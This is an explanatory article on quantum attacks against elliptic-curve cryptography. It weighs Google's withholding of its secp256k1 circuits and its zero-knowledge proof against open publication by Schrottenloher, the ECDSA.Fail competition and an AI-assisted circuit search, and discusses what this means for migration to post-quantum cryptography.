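Anthropic made a separate announcement on 30 November about the methods meant to replace elliptic curves. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that unreleased Claude models helped produce a new quantum algorithm against the mathematical problem behind two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures.

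The algorithm is faster than earlier ones only in theory, for extremely large numbers. At the sizes that real systems use, it is much slower than known attacks, which are already far too slow to be practical. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers formed days earlier, estimated that breaking today's encryption this way would take a number of quantum operations with at least 302 digits. For comparison, the number of Toffoli gates in Google's full attack on secp256k1 has eight digits.

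Anthropic said the finding made it somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long term, though it still counts them among the strongest public-key methods available. The review group considers improvements to the attack likely but leaves open whether they could ever make it practical. NIST has already chosen a backup, HQC, that relies on different mathematics. The finding is therefore a reason to build systems that can switch methods easily, not to stay with elliptic curves, for which an efficient quantum attack has been known since 1994.

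When Anthropic and OpenAI announced the weaknesses on 5 December, they did not name the methods affected. It is therefore unclear whether the weaknesses concern elliptic curves, and the announcement is not evidence about the October circuit. If the weaknesses gave ordinary computers a practical attack on 256-bit curves, the size of a quantum circuit would hardly matter any more, but neither company has said that they do.

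## How does its open publication compare with Google's decision to withhold its circuits?

Gu and colleagues made their paper, circuits and tests public. In March 2026, Google had published resource estimates for its attack on secp256k1 but kept the circuits secret, and Babbush and Neven had urged other research teams "to do the same to keep people safe".

### Why Google kept its circuits secret

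Researchers who estimate what a quantum attack would need have usually published their circuits in full so that others can check them. Google's team did so for its attacks on RSA. For elliptic curves, Babbush and colleagues withheld the circuits because they decided that quantum computing had advanced so far that detailed designs might one day help attackers. They still published estimates of the resources an attack would need, because people who greatly overestimate the machine required may put off replacing their cryptography.

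Babbush and colleagues compare Google's decision to withhold its circuits with the way security researchers handle software flaws. Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker first and publishes the details a few months later, so the maker has time to fix it. Researchers often wait longer if the flaw is hard to fix, for example because it is in hardware. Babbush and colleagues say elliptic-curve cryptography is also hard to fix. Cryptocurrencies are especially exposed because they usually can't reverse a fraudulent payment, so a thief needs only one forged signature.

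Google also wanted people to believe its estimates. The value of a cryptocurrency depends partly on public confidence, so an alarming estimate without evidence could do damage even if it was wrong. Babbush and Neven add that Google had been in contact with the US government about how to share the research, but they don't say what the government advised.

Craig Gidney, who designed the point-addition method, later recalled in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that he had found the improvement about a year earlier and meant to publish it as usual, until some people questioned whether that was wise. He thinks a code-breaking quantum computer is unlikely to arrive within years but puts the chance above 10 percent. If one did arrive that soon, some companies, especially hardware makers, might not replace their cryptography in time. The compromise was to publish a zero-knowledge proof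 instead of the circuits.

### What the proof shows

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. With the software Google used, for example, someone could prove that their two secret numbers add up to 5 without revealing whether the numbers are 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

Google kept its point-addition circuit secret. Its team wrote a program that runs a circuit on about 9,000 random inputs, checks the answers, and confirms that the numbers of gates and qubits stay within stated limits. Software then produced a short proof that the program had run on some circuit that passed. Anyone can check the proof, but it doesn't contain the circuit. The test inputs depend on the circuit, as in the ECDSA.Fail competition.

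A circuit that passes 9,000 random tests probably fails on fewer than one input in 3,000, which is good enough for Shor's algorithm. The proof does not cover Google's estimates of physical qubits and running time, which depend on separate assumptions about hardware.

On a NIST forum for post-quantum cryptography, Simon (2026) asked in *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* whether anyone had independently reviewed the attack, and expressed general doubt about claims that leave out the details. Marin Ivezic replied that Google's zero-knowledge proof was responsible disclosure and arguably stronger evidence than ordinary peer review for this kind of claim. Later in April, the security company Trail of Bits reported flaws in Google's checking program in *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*. Google has since fixed the flaws, which did not affect its scientific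 claims.

### How the secret came out

On 1 June, two months after Google's announcement, Schrottenloher published circuits with similar resource requirements, along with a full description and the code. The paper follows the earlier practice of making such results fully reproducible, and treats Google's arguments for secrecy as outside its scope.

Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher the same day and explained that the Google team had not expected the secret to last the year. Circuits for different purposes share components, so a technique that improves one usually improves others. In late 2025 the team had published a way to multiply numbers with fewer qubits, for use in the optimization algorithm DQI. The most resource-intensive step in Google's point addition is the same kind of multiplication. Google's March paper also described the overall structure of the attack, so anyone who connected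 the two papers had most of what they needed.

Gidney gives three reasons why proofs of this kind are likely to fail at keeping secrets. Announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem. Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. And the proof identifies the people who know the secret, so someone could threaten them to get it. Gidney concludes, "We should just publish openly."

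The timing fits the first two reasons. Nobody published a matching circuit in the months when only Google knew about the improvement, and one appeared two months after the announcement. But the DQI paper came out in between, so the lack of a public description of the key technique may have caused some of the delay.

All three reasons are objections to announcing a secret, so a team that said nothing would avoid them. But its silence would leave everyone else relying on outdated estimates, which Google was trying to prevent. Gidney's post is one researcher's view. Google's circuits were still unpublished in September, when *ECDSA.Fail* appeared.

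### The October release

Gu and colleagues give no reason in their abstract for publishing the elliptic-curve circuit openly, and they don't assess the risk of doing so. Neither does Anthropic in the summary that opens its post. Neither text mentions cryptography, and both describe aims only for the project as a whole.

The organisers of the ECDSA.Fail competition also published everything, and they explained why. *ECDSA.Fail* gives three reasons, which are to make the research reproducible, to inform assessments of the risk, and to encourage a timely move to post-quantum cryptography. It adds that a point-addition circuit is not an attack that anyone can run. The groups behind the two approaches overlap, since Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation is an author of both *ECDSA.Fail* and Google's March paper, and Gidney reviewed drafts of *ECDSA.Fail*.

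In March, the combined resource use of Google's circuits was roughly ten times lower than that of the best earlier work, so publishing them would have given away a large lead. By mid-October, Schrottenloher's circuits and hundreds of competition entries were public, and several had lower combined resource use than Claude's, so withholding Claude's circuit would have done little to hinder an attacker.

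The inversion method differs because it was new and others can build on it. It might also have been easier to keep secret than Google's central technique, which Google had already published for another purpose. Claude's way of recovering past choices in divsteps came from the elliptic-curve task itself. However, the September paper on reversible divsteps included an invitation for others to make an efficient version, so someone else might soon have found a similar method.

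### Checking the results and planning for them

By June, Ivezic had moved from defending the proof to agreeing with Gidney. In *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, Ivezic (2026) argues that security teams can use Schrottenloher's numbers with confidence because anyone can inspect the circuits and code.

Supporters of withholding can answer that Google's proof had already confirmed almost the same numbers. A bank deciding when to replace its encryption needs to know how large a quantum computer would have to be to break it, and a list of gates would not help with that. This seems right for planning, provided the bank trusts the proof. Trail of Bits points out that a zero-knowledge proof still requires trust, but shifts some of it from experts in the field to the software that produces and checks the proof.

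Open circuits are more useful to other researchers. To estimate how long an attack would take on its own kind of machine, a hardware company has to lay out every operation, which it can't do with a hidden circuit. Alice & Bob's October estimate, for instance, has the same number of logical qubits as Schrottenloher's larger circuit with its table look-ups. Estimates for several kinds of hardware give a better idea of the threat than an estimate for one.

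Other researchers can also improve an open circuit, which could help attackers. Participants in the ECDSA.Fail competition built on one another's entries until the circuit's combined resource use was less than half that of Google's, and an attacker can download the result. The usual reply is that no attacker has a quantum computer that can run it, while organisations can act on the warning now. This is convincing today but will become less so as quantum computers approach the required size.

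### Time for the owners of exposed keys

The strongest argument for withholding is that people need time to move to new keys. How much withholding helps depends on whether the secret lasts as long as the move. Google's secret lasted two months, while its own deadline for changing its systems is 2029. According to *ECDSA.Fail*, US guidance calls for new digital signatures in sensitive federal systems by 2031, and a draft NIST timetable runs to 2035.

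Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million bitcoins are both dormant and open to quantum attack. Many are dormant because someone lost the private key, so nobody can transfer them to safer addresses. Keeping the circuits secret could only postpone the theft of these coins while Bitcoin's users and governments decide what to do about them. Options in Google's paper include making the coins unusable and regulating their recovery, as some countries regulate the salvage of sunken treasure.

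In the NIST forum thread that Simon started, Jeffrey Burdges saw no problem with disclosure, because a well-funded attacker can hire people who will eventually reproduce the result. Anyone able to build a code-breaking quantum computer could presumably also afford a few specialists in quantum circuits. Secrecy might be more effective against criminals who rented time on someone else's machine, since they might be able to pay for the computation but lack the expertise to design it.

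Trail of Bits doesn't judge whether Google was right to withhold the circuits, but it argues that a zero-knowledge proof is no substitute for eventually publishing the details. For ordinary software, it recommends waiting 30 days after a fix becomes available before publishing them.

That rule is hard to apply to elliptic curves, because the fix could mean two things. The waiting period ended long ago if the fix is the post-quantum standards that NIST published in 2024, but it has not begun if the fix is a version of Bitcoin that uses such standards. Google's argument depends on the second reading, because a standard does not protect anyone until their software uses it. But the embargo would then have to last for years, and no single team can enforce it when others are free to publish.

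### How long can a secret last against AI search?

Google's circuits probably wouldn't have stayed secret for long even without AI, since Gidney attributes Schrottenloher's success to reading the team's earlier papers. AI search makes later secrets harder to keep because it helps turn an idea into an efficient circuit faster. Participants in the ECDSA.Fail competition submitted 826 entries in about eight weeks, and Claude's search took 53 hours.

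Google's proof may have made such searches easier. Google had to publish its test program so that outsiders could check the proof, and the competition's organisers then built on that program. The stated resource counts also gave everyone a target. A team that wanted to keep its circuit secret for longer could publish the counts without a test program, but outsiders would then have to take its word for them.

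Even that might not gain much time, because anyone can write a test for point addition from textbook formulas. Secrets about quantum programs that ordinary computers can't test may not be much safer, since the AI agents that Shirobokov and colleagues used also improved some of those programs.

None of this proves that AI agents could have worked out Google's design by themselves. The competitors took their central idea from Schrottenloher, and Claude arrived at a different circuit. But an attacker doesn't need Google's circuit if another one works about as well.

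If AI keeps shortening these searches, withholding a circuit will give organisations less and less extra time to replace their cryptography, which will still take years. Published results will also become a less reliable guide to what attackers can do, because a government or company could run the same kind of search and tell nobody. Organisations that base their plans on the best public circuit should therefore allow for a better unpublished one.
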